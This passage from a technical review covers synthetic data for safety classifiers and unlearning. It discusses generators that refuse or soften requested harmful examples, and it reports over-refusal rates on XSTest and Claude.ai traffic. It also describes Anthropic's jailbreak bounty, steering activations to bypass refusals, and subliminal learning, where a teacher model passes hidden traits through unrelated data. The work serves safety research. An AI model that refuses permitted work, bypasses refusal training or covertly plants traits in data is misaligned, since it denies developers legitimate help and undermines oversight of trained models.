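No published study seems to have changed only the language model that writes the lists or captions. CRCE compared o1's lists with random nearby embeddings and found that the lists were better at removing the target and its synonyms. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) comes closest, but it compares a language model with a fixed rule rather than with another language model. Its main experiments choose anchors by the rule, such as replacing "a painting by" an artist with "a painting", and an appendix has GPT-5.3 choose them instead.

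Researchers keep using whichever language model is current. *TEA* (August 2026) used GPT-5.3 Instant to write both its concept prompts and its anchors. The choice of model may hardly matter for cats and churches, but it seems more likely to matter for nudity and living people, where a language model may refuse to write the phrases. CRCE's lists don't cover nudity.

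## Refusals and softened examples in classifier training data

Developers who train safety classifiers need thousands of examples of hate speech, scams or requests for help with weapons. These are the texts that a safety-trained generator is most likely to avoid writing.

Generating harmful training examples can go wrong in four ways. The generator may refuse, leaving a refusal message in place of the example. The developer's software may detect the failure and drop the prompt, leaving an unnoticed gap in the data. The generator may write something milder than requested. Or it may write about preventing the harm instead, for example by answering a request for a scam email with advice on spotting scams.

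A dropped prompt only leaves the classifier without information, while prevention advice labelled as harmful gives it false information. Suppose a developer asks for 1,000 scam emails, receives 700 plus 300 pieces of advice about avoiding scams, and labels all 1,000 as harmful. The harmless part of the data contains another 600 pieces of similar advice. Classifiers usually learn by minimising a loss called cross-entropy. If the classifier can't tell the two groups of advice apart, the score that minimises this loss is the share of the advice with a harmful label:

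$$p^* = \frac{n_{\text{harmful}}}{n_{\text{harmful}} + n_{\text{harmless}}} = \frac{300}{300 + 600} \approx 0.33$$

A developer who blocks everything that scores above 0.3 would then block advice about avoiding scams.

### The generator's idea of harm

Even when a language model agrees to write unsafe examples, its definition of unsafe may differ from the one the classifier needs. In *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, a report from IBM Research, Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026) warn that asking a language model for unsafe examples produces "outputs that reflect the generating model's alignment, not the target policy". Two of their sample policies differ on alcohol. One, for places where adults may drink, forbids helping minors to get beer. The other, for places that prohibit alcohol, also forbids recommending a bar. Most language models will recommend a bar, so asking one for "unsafe" questions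 about alcohol probably wouldn't produce a request for a bar recommendation.

Their pipeline therefore includes the policy and some sample requests in the generator's instructions. Granite Guardian, a safety classifier, then discards any generated request that doesn't break the policy. Baracaldo and colleagues compared this with an earlier version that didn't use the policy. For some risks, open models had trouble writing malicious requests, and the earlier version had let safe ones through "without warning". They give no figure for how often this happened. They attribute the trouble to a lack of knowledge and addressed it by giving the generator more sample requests, but a model trained to avoid harmful content would have produced much the same result.

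The pipeline also keeps generating until it has as many examples as the developer asked for. If a generator writes only the mildest requests that still break the policy, they will all count toward the total, which will look fine.

### Refusals that get through

Refusals are the easiest failure to detect, but a model may refuse to work with a toxic text even when the task is to clean it up. *SynthDetoxM* (2025) used language models to rewrite toxic sentences politely and needed a separately trained classifier to remove refusals from the results.

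For *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), researchers asked several models to edit social media posts, and the models refused some that contained hate speech or other offensive content. The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B to find the refusals and excluded them from the analysis. Their instructions count a response as a valid edit if it could itself be a social media post, even if it moralises. This rule makes sense for a study of online opinion, but a classifier developer who copied it would keep a plea for tolerance that the generator had written in place of a hateful post.

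*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open safety classifier from the company Astroware AI, covers 46 languages. Its developers created the training prompts in English and had several language models translate them. One model replied with a refusal in Swahili. The filter at the time looked for English refusal phrases, so the refusal went into the data with a harmless label.

The replacement filter compares each text's embedding with those of 16 standard refusals in several languages, and removes the text if its similarity to the closest one is above 0.72. In the developers' tests, refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95 and genuine translations between 0.40 and 0.61, so the two groups are easy to separate. Removing a refusal fixes only the label, because the harmful example it replaced is still missing in Swahili.

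### Counting what drops out

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, give a formula for such gaps. They wanted the open model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. To make training data, they instructed the model to refuse each harmful prompt and had another model, WildGuard, check that it did. The dropped prompts are

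$$D = H \setminus f^{-1}(\text{Ref})$$

Here $H$ is the set of harmful prompts, $f$ is the process of generating and labelling responses, and $f^{-1}(\text{Ref})$ contains the prompts for which that process produced an accepted refusal. The backslash means "except for".

In this study the model failed by complying, which is the reverse of the problem in classifier training, so the numbers don't show how often generators refuse to write harmful text. A classifier developer could still use the same counting method, replacing "accepted refusal" with "accepted harmful example".

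With one attempt per prompt, 8,009 of 40,293 prompts (19.88%) dropped out. López-Ávila and colleagues suggest that these may be the hardest prompts. Retrying, first with a fresh sample and then with stronger instructions, reduced the failures to 79 (0.20%). They also tried a repair that takes less compute, called Graft, which attaches a general refusal written for one prompt to another. Classifier developers could copy the retries but not Graft, because a harmful answer has to fit its question.

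It's unclear whether filling the gap improved the final model, and López-Ávila and colleagues don't claim that it did. They tested the model on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that look dangerous. When the training mix included ordinary answers from an outside dataset, the model refused 15.2% of these prompts without Graft and 25.2% with it. When the ordinary answers came from Qwen3-8B itself, the model refused 5.2% without Graft and 4.4% with it. In other runs, changing only the random seed moved this score by up to 8 points, so smaller differences could partly be chance.

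$D$ also includes only prompts that a person or model has already written. If a type of manipulation is missing from $H$, the pipeline can't drop it, and the drop rate will look good however large the coverage gap is.

### Milder text with a harmful label

A refusal filter can't detect when a generator complies but softens the text. Softening seemed the best explanation for Llama 3's weak biosecurity text, and research on hate speech comes somewhat closer to testing that explanation.

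In *ToxiGAN*, Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026) took four collections of online posts, including HateXplain, and replaced half of each training set with generated text. They then trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to classify the posts. The table shows F1 scores for hate, out of 100, which combine the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags.

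| Source of the added posts | BERT, average | RoBERTa, average | BERT, HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 46.4 | 34.6 |
| Real posts | 46.4 | 48.8 | 37.7 |
| Translation into another language and back | 45.6 | 47.2 | 34.7 |
| Mistral 7B, shown five real posts | 45.5 | 47.9 | 36.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 45.3 | 46.4 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o | 43.9 | 47.0 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.7 | 45.6 | 26.0 |
| ToxiGAN | 46.7 | 48.4 | 36.9 |

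On average, adding GPT-4.1's posts was worse than adding nothing. Li and colleagues suspect that safety training led the models to write fluent but diluted text. Llama 3.2, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were all prompted with the same method, ToxiCraft, so the generator is close to the only difference between them in this comparison.

The evidence for softening is weaker than these averages suggest. The study measured the toxicity of ToxiGAN's posts but not of the language models' posts, and it reports no refusal rates. Its links for two of the models lead to GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest version of GPT-4.1, and to a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, so limited ability may partly explain their results. The ranking also depends on the classifier, since GPT-4o's posts were worse than Llama's for BERT and better for RoBERTa. In a collection of tweets labelled for racism and sexism, where safety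 training should matter a great deal, GPT-4o's posts raised BERT's score from 68.1 to 72.6, more than any other language model's posts did.

With BERT, most of the drop came from HateXplain, where GPT-4.1's posts lowered the score by 8.6 points. This version of HateXplain puts merely offensive posts in the same class as normal ones, so if GPT-4.1 wrote a rude post when asked for a hateful one, the example would be mislabeled. This might explain why softening would hurt more here than elsewhere, but it's a guess without a measure of how hateful the generated posts were.

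ToxiGAN avoids the problem by asking a language model only for neutral posts. Small networks, which have no safety training, then learn to write posts that differ in meaning from the neutral ones but still look like real toxic posts. For a BERT classifier, adding these posts to the training data worked about as well as adding real ones.

*Fight Fire with Fire* (2021) reports better results with generated hate speech, large amounts of which improved detection across several models and datasets. Few language models were trained to refuse at the time. However, the two studies differ in many other ways, so safety training may not explain the difference in results.

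A switch from harm to prevention is harder to document because the result stays on topic and uses many of the right words. One of GPT-4o-mini's biosecurity samples, which recommended working with local communities, looks like an example. The clearest description is in *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025), where the researchers deliberately told a model to deflect harmful requests by, for example, explaining the consequences, offering educational information or steering towards a safer topic. A safety-trained generator may do the same without instructions, and a filter that looks for apologies would miss it.

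### How Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic generated its classifier training data with a language model that had not been trained to refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to check what users send to Claude and another to check its answers. They started from a constitution that separates restricted from permitted content. For chemical weapons, the restricted content covers acquiring and producing certain chemicals. The permitted content covers harmless chemistry, such as the chemistry of baking; harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing; and ordinary subjects, such as gardening. Phishing is permitted because this classifier is meant to block only chemical weapons content.

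A helpful-only model then wrote questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Sharma and colleagues instructed another language model to filter out accidental refusals, because even helpful-only models sometimes refuse or go off topic. They translated and paraphrased the examples and wrapped them in known jailbreaks to add variety. They also added harmless texts from outside contractors.

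The way the output classifier learns makes a stray refusal particularly harmful. It has to stop an answer partway through, so it gives a score after every token (a word or part of a word). Its loss on a text of $T$ tokens is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

The label $y$ is 1 if the whole text is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and $p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})$ is the classifier's score after the first $T'$ tokens. The cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is large when the score is far from the label. The next-token prediction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$, weighted by $\lambda$, discourages overfitting. Because every prefix of a text gets the label of the whole text, the classifier would learn to raise its score from the first words of an apology if a refusal were labeled harmful in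 the training data.

Anthropic tested a first version by inviting 405 people to break it and offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one prompting strategy that would get detailed answers to nearly all of ten dangerous questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, and nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a helpful-only model gives. In nine of the 113 reports, however, participants got that much detail on more than six questions. This version was far too strict for real use because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai.

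A later version was much more practical. It raised the share of new jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons that failed from 14% to over 95%. Refusals of ordinary conversations rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and running costs rose by 23.7%.

### What the permitted examples do

When Sharma and colleagues removed the data generated from the permitted side of the constitution but kept the contractors' harmless texts, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks. Including the generated data improved robustness by more than 40%.

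Harmless examples help a classifier catch harmful requests, probably because they allow a lower threshold, the score above which the classifier blocks a text. Developers set the threshold to keep false alarms below some limit. If the classifier gives high scores to innocent chemistry questions, they have to raise the threshold, which also lets some attacks through. Leaving out any one of the three permitted groups also made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier.

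López-Ávila and colleagues found a similar benefit when training a model to refuse. They added about 5,000 harmless prompts, each written to pair with a harmful prompt on the same topic. On new pairs, refusals of the harmless prompts fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%.

The examples of permitted content can also have gaps. The chemical weapons classifiers wrongly blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's limited ability, and larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes. The constitution may also have contributed, because the chemistry it permits is mostly about everyday products, industry and school lessons. A classifier might therefore learn to associate expert detail with harm.

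More training data and more kinds of augmentation also improved the classifiers. But none of these experiments changed the generator, so they don't show how much the helpful-only model contributed. Anthropic could test this by having the ordinary Claude write a second training set from the same constitution, then comparing the classifiers trained on each set at the same false alarm rate.

### Too few refusals

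A generator that always complies causes a different problem for classifiers that check answers. These classifiers need to learn that a refusal is a safe answer to a dangerous question, so their training data should include some refusals.

Ghosh and colleagues created Aegis 2.0, a dataset of 34,248 samples for training safety classifiers. They took prompts from existing collections and had Mistral 7B, an early open model with little safety training, write the answers. Mistral complied with so many harmful prompts that the data had too few refusals, so they had Gemma 2 27B, a newer model from Google, write another 5,200 refusals. These made up 30% of the final prompt-and-answer pairs.

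The added refusals made little difference overall. Averaged over four outside tests, the F1 score was 0.803 without them and 0.808 with them. It rose from 0.847 to 0.883 on the answers in XSTest but fell from 0.771 to 0.757 on another set of answers. On the dataset's own test questions, the classifier did slightly better without the refusals. Ghosh and colleagues call the improvement "important", which somewhat overstates it.

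The labels on the answers mattered much more than the number of refusals. Human annotators had judged each conversation as a whole, so a polite refusal to a dangerous question could be labeled "unsafe". Ghosh and colleagues corrected this by having three language models judge the answers separately. In a version of the classifier without the added refusals and the finer risk categories, returning to the original labels lowered the F1 score from 0.753 to 0.511 on one set of answers and from 0.789 to 0.521 on the other.

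HaloGuard checks only users' prompts, so its developers filter refusals out of the data at every step. They also pair harmful prompts with harmless ones that share the topic and much of the vocabulary. Another model reviews most of the records against the constitution and rewrites those that have drifted from it instead of dropping them. This preserves the number of examples, but a cautious reviewer could soften them further.

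A less obvious risk is that translators may soften threats to different degrees, which would teach the classifier a different standard for each translator's languages. Qwen models handled the Chinese, Indian and African languages, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B handled Arabic, Persian and Urdu, and xAI's Grok 4.20 handled the European and Southeast Asian ones. HaloGuard's developers balanced the harmful and harmless examples within each language because an early version that translated only harmful prompts had learned to treat unfamiliar scripts as a sign of danger, and flagged the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today". Balancing the number of examples doesn't ensure that the harmful ones are equally severe across languages, and *HaloGuard 1.0* doesn't describe a check for this.

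HaloGuard's smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, still averages an F1 score of 90.9 on seven public benchmarks, higher than open classifiers with up to 27 billion parameters. Some of the training prompts were written in the style of the training sets for several of these benchmarks, which may have helped.

### Whether a helpful-only model is enough

Using a helpful-only model to write the training examples avoids most refusals and should also reduce softening, though none of these studies measured that directly. The examples still can't cover attacks outside the model's knowledge. Sharma and colleagues also used helpful-only answers to decide what a successful jailbreak should contain, so a route to a weapon that the model can't describe may be missing from both the training examples and the marking scheme.

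Using a more compliant model can also mean using one with less knowledge. Mistral 7B was compliant enough for Aegis 2.0, but it dates from 2023 and has much less knowledge than current models. In translation, HaloGuard's developers found a lack of ability that removing safety training wouldn't have fixed. More than 27% of one model's Yoruba output got stuck in repetition.

Some evidence about models that don't refuse comes from Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*. They altered the internal activations of several open models to bypass refusals, then had them turn neutral sentences into toxic ones. They used the results to train small models to rewrite toxic sentences politely. These models scored between 0.428 and 0.459 on a measure that combines politeness, fluency and preserved meaning, compared with 0.481 for a model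 trained on human-written toxic versions of the same neutral sentences.

Pletenev and colleagues attribute the generated data's worse results to its narrow vocabulary. In one generated set, a single swear word appeared 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human set appeared 6,080 times. Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because a set with 310 different insults gave a better score than one with 342. The human data also had an advantage, since the test sentences came from the same collection. The generators did produce toxic text, but it was a poorer guide to human toxicity than text written by people.

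Removing refusals may not remove a model's assumptions about what counts as harmful, either. Sharma and colleagues built classifiers from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The base model, trained only to predict text, performed best. The safety-trained version did worse, probably because it had already learned a broader idea of harm than the constitution's. The helpful-only version also did worse, probably for similar reasons. Although these models were trained to classify text rather than write the examples, a generator could carry over the same assumptions.

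Helpful-only models can also err in the other direction. Anthropic used one to write new attacks automatically, and this process also produced examples meant to be benign. Many of these benign examples were too close to the restricted categories to be useful, so Sharma and colleagues left the data from this process out of the later version.

A model's definition of harm can affect much more text when the model supplies labels. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), 10,000 labels from GPT-4 shaped the filtering of 600 billion tokens of training text, so a consistent error in those labels could cause many filtering mistakes. Using a helpful-only generator wouldn't fix this, because the error comes from how the labelling model classifies harm.

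Most developers outside the large AI companies can't get a helpful-only version of a leading model, but they can count refusals and rejected examples by category before discarding them. HaloGuard's developers keep their rejected and rewritten records for this kind of analysis, and they treat repeated failures in one category as a sign that that category's rules or generation prompt need fixing.

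## Repetition, shared gaps and inherited biases

A generator that never refuses can still describe a concept too narrowly. If a developer asks it for 5,000 chapters on biosecurity, most of them may be about quarantine and hand-washing. This is mode collapse, in which a model produces a few similar answers where many different ones would be valid. A refusal filter can't catch it because each chapter is acceptable on its own, and the repetition is only visible across the whole set.

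### Two ways to measure diversity

Self-BLEU measures repeated wording. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts how many of a text's short word sequences also appear in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each text in a set against all the others and takes the average:

$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{BLEU}\big(x_i,\ \{x_j : j \ne i\}\big)$$

A score near 1 means that the texts reuse each other's phrases, so higher scores mean less diversity.

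Average embedding distance is meant to measure repeated meaning. It turns each text into an embedding $e_i$ and averages the distance over all pairs:

$$\bar{d} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\big)$$

The cosine is the similarity of two embeddings, so a similarity of 0.8 is a distance of 0.2.

The two measures can give different results. "Harry's owl is called Hedwig" and "Hedwig is the name of Harry's bird" have no two-word sequence in common, so a measure of wording scores them as diverse, although they state the same fact. "Harry's owl is called Hedwig" and "Ron's rat is called Scabbers" share the sequence "is called" and so look more repetitive, but a forget set containing both covers two facts. A good embedding would put the first pair closer together than the second.

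Neither measure accounts for the intended scope. For example, GPT-4o-mini's passage about tea drinking in Asia makes its biosecurity set more diverse by both measures but doesn't close any gap in coverage.

### How similar different models are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied more than 70 language models and described 25 in detail. They sampled 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users, using settings that encourage variety. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Randomly paired answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. A sampling method designed to increase diversity helped only a little, and 61.2% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

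Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the results compared time to a river and most of the rest to a weaver. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may therefore add little real diversity.

In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 models write 1.1 million poems. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, but many other habits were specific to one family of models. For example, "plea" appeared in 26% to 53% of the poems by Google's Gemma 3 models and in at most 2% of any other model's.

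The poems also contained many uncommon rhymes. Even the model with the smallest range rhymed nearly 3,800 different words, though the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of each model's rhymes. In a much smaller collection of published human poems, the most common 1% made up 12%. A model's usual output can therefore make its knowledge look narrower than it is. But uncommon material may have little effect in a forget set, because an unlearning run may use only a small part of the generated text.

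The other study challenges the use of embedding similarity. Answers to the same request share a topic, so their embeddings will be fairly close even if the answers differ in substance. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning. The ratings correlated at 0.417 with embedding similarity and at 0.606 with a measure that matches the two answers sentence by sentence.

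They then compared 18 models on 25 measures, using a score that corrects for the shared topic:

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

$D_{\text{intra}}$ is the average distance between answers from the same model, $D_{\text{inter}}$ is the distance between answers from different models, and $D_{\text{random}}$ is the distance between random answers. If $N$ is 1, switching to another model adds no more variety than asking the same model again. For embeddings,

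$$N = \frac{0.895 - 0.176}{0.895 - 0.101} \approx 0.91$$

Sentence matching gives about 0.80, and BLEU, which looks at wording, gives 0.34. The models mostly made the same points in different words.

Qiu and colleagues also followed five model families from 2024 to 2026. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. The distance between models fell by 10.0% when measured with embeddings but rose by 9.6% when measured by sentence matching. The claim that all models are converging therefore looks too strong, but the claim that each model repeats itself has held up, and the repetition may be increasing. Most of the models were small, and larger ones may behave differently.

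Sentence matching is probably the most relevant of these measures for someone building a forget set, because it comes closest to measuring whether two texts contain the same facts. A score of 0.80 suggests that a second generator would add a few new facts. But that score comes from slogans, advice and other everyday requests, and may not hold for technical subjects. Models may agree more on those because there are correct answers, or less because they refuse different things.

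### When a second generator helps

If one generator omits the topics in $O_1$ and another omits those in $O_2$, their combined examples omit

$$O_{\text{mix}} = O_1 \cap O_2$$

which is the set of topics that both leave out. Suppose a concept has 100 topics and each generator omits 20 of them. If the omissions are unrelated, about four topics will be missing from the combined set. If both generators avoid the same 15 topics because their makers trained them to, at least 15 will be missing, however many texts the developer collects.

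Mixing can therefore greatly reduce accidental gaps, such as a favourite metaphor or a forgotten subfield, but it can do little about gaps with a shared cause. Shared causes are most likely for the most dangerous material, because the large AI companies train their models to withhold much the same things. The similarity scores above don't measure this overlap, because they come from harmless requests.

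When the size of the forget set is fixed, adding a second generator's text also leaves less room for the first's. Llama 3's biosecurity text worked much less well on Mistral than Mistral's own did, so replacing half of Mistral's text with Llama 3's might well have made removal worse. Zhu and colleagues tested each generator's text separately, so their results don't show whether it would have. A developer could easily check whether mixing is worthwhile by taking a list of topics from an expert or a textbook index and seeing which ones each generator's text mentions. If the same topics are missing from both, a second generator won't help, but adding those topics to the prompt might.

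### Whether diversity improves removal

Zhu and colleagues designed their textbook pipeline to produce varied text, and tested it by removing steps one at a time. The full version goes from subdomains to bullet points for four audiences, then to chapters. The simplest version only prompts GPT-4o-mini for chapters about the domain. The utility scores, which rise with forgetting and fall with lost general ability, are averages over two target models and three unlearning methods.

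| Version | Biosecurity: Self-BLEU | Biosecurity: utility | Cybersecurity: Self-BLEU | Cybersecurity: utility | Harry Potter: Self-BLEU | Harry Potter: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 0.758 | 17.83 | 0.811 | 17.33 | 0.778 | 28.05 |
| No bullet points | 0.880 | 13.50 | 0.880 | 17.38 | – | – |
| No bullet points or audiences | 0.899 | 12.71 | 0.903 | 17.80 | – | – |
| Chapters only | 0.930 | 14.17 | 0.930 | 16.93 | 0.913 | 21.67 |

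Each step of the pipeline made the wording more varied. In biosecurity, the full pipeline also had the best utility, but the most repetitive set did better than the two in between, so utility didn't consistently rise with diversity. In cybersecurity, utility barely changed.

The biosecurity average hides large differences between methods:

| Unlearning method | Mistral, full pipeline | Mistral, chapters only | Llama 3, full pipeline | Llama 3, chapters only |
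|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.4 | 26.8 | 15.5 | 20.3 |
| Representation Rerouting | 21.5 | 16.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 |
| ELM | 13.5 | 7.3 | 12.6 | 9.6 |

With RMU, the least diverse set worked better than the full set on both models. It lowered Llama 3's WMDP score to 40.9%, while the full set lowered it to 49.2%. With Representation Rerouting, Llama 3 scored 64.1% with the least diverse set and 37.7% with the full set. The combination of Llama 3 and Representation Rerouting accounts for more than half of the full pipeline's advantage over each of the other versions. Without it, the full pipeline averages 17.1 and the others average 15.4, 14.2 and 16.0.

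RMU may do well with repetitive text because it responds strongly to vocabulary. Chapters written from the single word "biosecurity" probably repeat the field's central terms, while chapters for schoolchildren about health customs probably use them less often. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The flat cybersecurity result is weak evidence that diversity doesn't matter there. With RMU and Representation Rerouting, every version of the text brought both models to between 23.7% and 27.6%, about the score expected from guessing, so those runs could hardly show a difference between versions. ELM left more room for a difference, and the chapters-only set did clearly worse on Mistral (7.5 against 14.7) and slightly better on Llama 3.

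The Harry Potter results support diversity most consistently. The full pipeline had the higher score in all six combinations of model and method, although one was practically a tie. With Representation Rerouting, for example, Llama 3 scored 25.5% on the Harry Potter questions after training on the full set and 42.5% after training on the chapters-only set.

Even this doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. Removing a step changes which topics the chapters cover and how advanced they are, and the simpler versions also drew on 5,000 chapters instead of 4,000. A subdomain list might help only because it makes GPT-4o-mini cover ten areas. If so, a set with the same coverage but repetitive wording would work just as well. Comparing two sets with the same facts, one with varied wording and one without, would separate the effect of wording from that of coverage.

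### Diversity in data for safety detectors

A study from May 2026 examines the same question for classifiers. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, generated unwanted text without asking for it in words. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations as it writes:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \lambda\mathbf{v}$$

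In the simplest version, $\mathbf{v}$ is the average activation on examples of the unwanted behaviour minus the average on acceptable examples, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The researchers calculated the vectors from 128 pairs of examples, using four methods and targeting four behaviours: toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and unfaithfulness to a source text.

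Stronger steering made the text match the target behaviour better, but also less coherent and usually less varied. Diversity across the whole set of texts, measured by how well the set compressed, fell with steering strength in seven of the eight combinations of model and behaviour. A larger generator didn't solve the problem. On a combined score for success, coherence and diversity, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 was significantly better than the 32-billion version in eight of 16 comparisons and significantly worse in two.

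Deshpande and colleagues then replaced the unwanted examples in existing training sets with text from the smaller model and trained Mistral 7B as a detector. They tested it on real examples and compared it with a detector trained on text that the smaller model wrote in response to adversarial prompts.

The best steering setting beat prompting for three of the four behaviours, but only 41 of all 136 settings did. Steering every layer beat prompting in 29 of 112 runs: 19 for unfaithfulness, eight for sycophancy, two for hallucination and none for toxicity. Steering a single layer, tested only for unfaithfulness, beat it in 12 of 24. Each behaviour had at least 28 steering runs but only one prompting run, so steering had more chances to get a good result by luck.

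The runs with the most blatant examples tended to produce worse detectors. For unfaithfulness, the correlation between steering success and detector performance was −0.57. Keeping only the generated examples that a model rates as the clearest violations could therefore make a detector worse, because those examples may not resemble the violations it has to detect in practice.

Measuring how varied the phrasing was helped modestly to predict which settings would work. Adding this diversity measure to a score that combined success and coherence raised the score's correlation with detector performance for unfaithfulness from −0.05 to 0.27. In the single-layer runs, the combined scores with diversity had correlations of 0.62 to 0.65. But in the all-layer runs for unfaithfulness, coherence alone reached 0.60, so diversity wasn't the best predictor there. Steering strength changed success, coherence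 and diversity together, so the study can't show that more diversity alone would have produced a better detector.

### When a generator relies on a shortcut

Generated text can also pass on the mistakes of the model that wrote it. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested this with natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models often answer yes when every word of the second sentence appears in the first. This shortcut usually works, but it fails on "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog".

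They trained one copy of Llama 2 7B to write new examples and another to do the task, then trained the second copy further on the examples the first had written. They expected scores to rise on ordinary questions and fall on HANS, a test of cases where such shortcuts fail.

The generator exaggerated the pattern. Of its "yes" examples, 3.9% had complete word overlap, compared with 1.6% of those in the original human-written data. But overlap also became about twice as common among the other answers, so it was only slightly better evidence for "yes" than before. Training on the generated examples mostly didn't strengthen the shortcut. The expected result appeared clearly from only one of six starting points, although training on the original data usually gave better HANS scores than training on the generated data.

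Zhang and Pavlick then selected generated examples so that complete overlap always meant "yes". Accuracy on the hard cases fell towards zero. A strong enough bias in the generator can therefore do serious damage, but a mild one doesn't necessarily grow when another model trains on the generated text. The study covers one task and one fairly old model.

### Subliminal learning

Some inherited traits are harder to spot because the text has no visible connection to them. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025, a "teacher" model with some trait writes unrelated text, and a "student" model trained on it picks up the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard anything that isn't a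 number, train the student on 10,000 of the remaining sequences, and ask for its favourite animal. The student answers "cat" more often than it did before training.

The proposed explanation is that if the teacher and student began as the same model, a training step that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, which changes its other answers too.

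Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They trained students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, whose number depends on a setting called rank. When the teacher's trait was a love of wolves, the student named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it did so in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The 50.4% came from using the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) in training and testing, and it fell to 12.9% when the test used an empty prompt. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights, and it never appeared in Llama 3.1.

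*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) found transfer under broader conditions. It occurred when all the weights were trained, which contradicts the title of the earlier paper. The experiments also varied what the teacher and student had in common. When both were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in a control group, and the median rise among them was 35.3 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, the share was 19% and the median rise 0.8 points. Between two different model families, Pythia and OLMo, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. Shared origins make the effect much stronger but aren't necessary. The models were small, most with 160 million parameters, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current models.

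Part of the signal can come from how often each number occurs. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only those frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. If frequencies alone can carry a preference, a generator's tendency to overuse certain words might also carry something, although number sequences are very different from textbook chapters.

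Selecting from existing texts can also produce hidden effects. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses a method that scores pairs of preferred and rejected answers by how much a biasing instruction shifts a model towards the preferred one, and keeps the highest-scoring pairs. Training on these pairs strengthened the trait targeted by the instruction, and the effect carried over to different student models. The selecting model writes none of the text, so the result is relevant to developers who use a language model only to filter a forget set.

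### Social bias in harmless-looking text

Cho, Kim and colleagues showed in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (August 2026) that stories and code can carry a social stereotype even after filters have removed every reference to the stereotyped group. They tested for this with ambiguous questions whose right answer is "unknown". After training on the stories, three student models gave more stereotyped answers, with average increases of 16 to 25 points on the study's bias score. Code had a smaller effect, and mathematics had almost none. The models' general abilities hardly changed, so an ordinary benchmark wouldn't have revealed the bias.

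The teacher had been deliberately made less safe and given an instruction stating the stereotype. When an ordinary teacher wrote the data, the students' bias scores fell slightly. The effect was much weaker between model families. Mistral's score rose by 19.3 points with data from its own family and by 6.6 with data from Llama, while OLMo's rose by 13.5 with its own family's data and fell by 2.7 with Llama's. The result shows a serious risk for developers who download data from strangers, but it's much weaker evidence that a normal generator passes on its prejudices by accident.

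Cho and colleagues also tested a way to screen data by checking whether a stated bias makes the texts more predictable to a model. The check flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. But the developer has to guess which bias to look for, and the check worked less well for weaker biases.

### Why removal may behave differently

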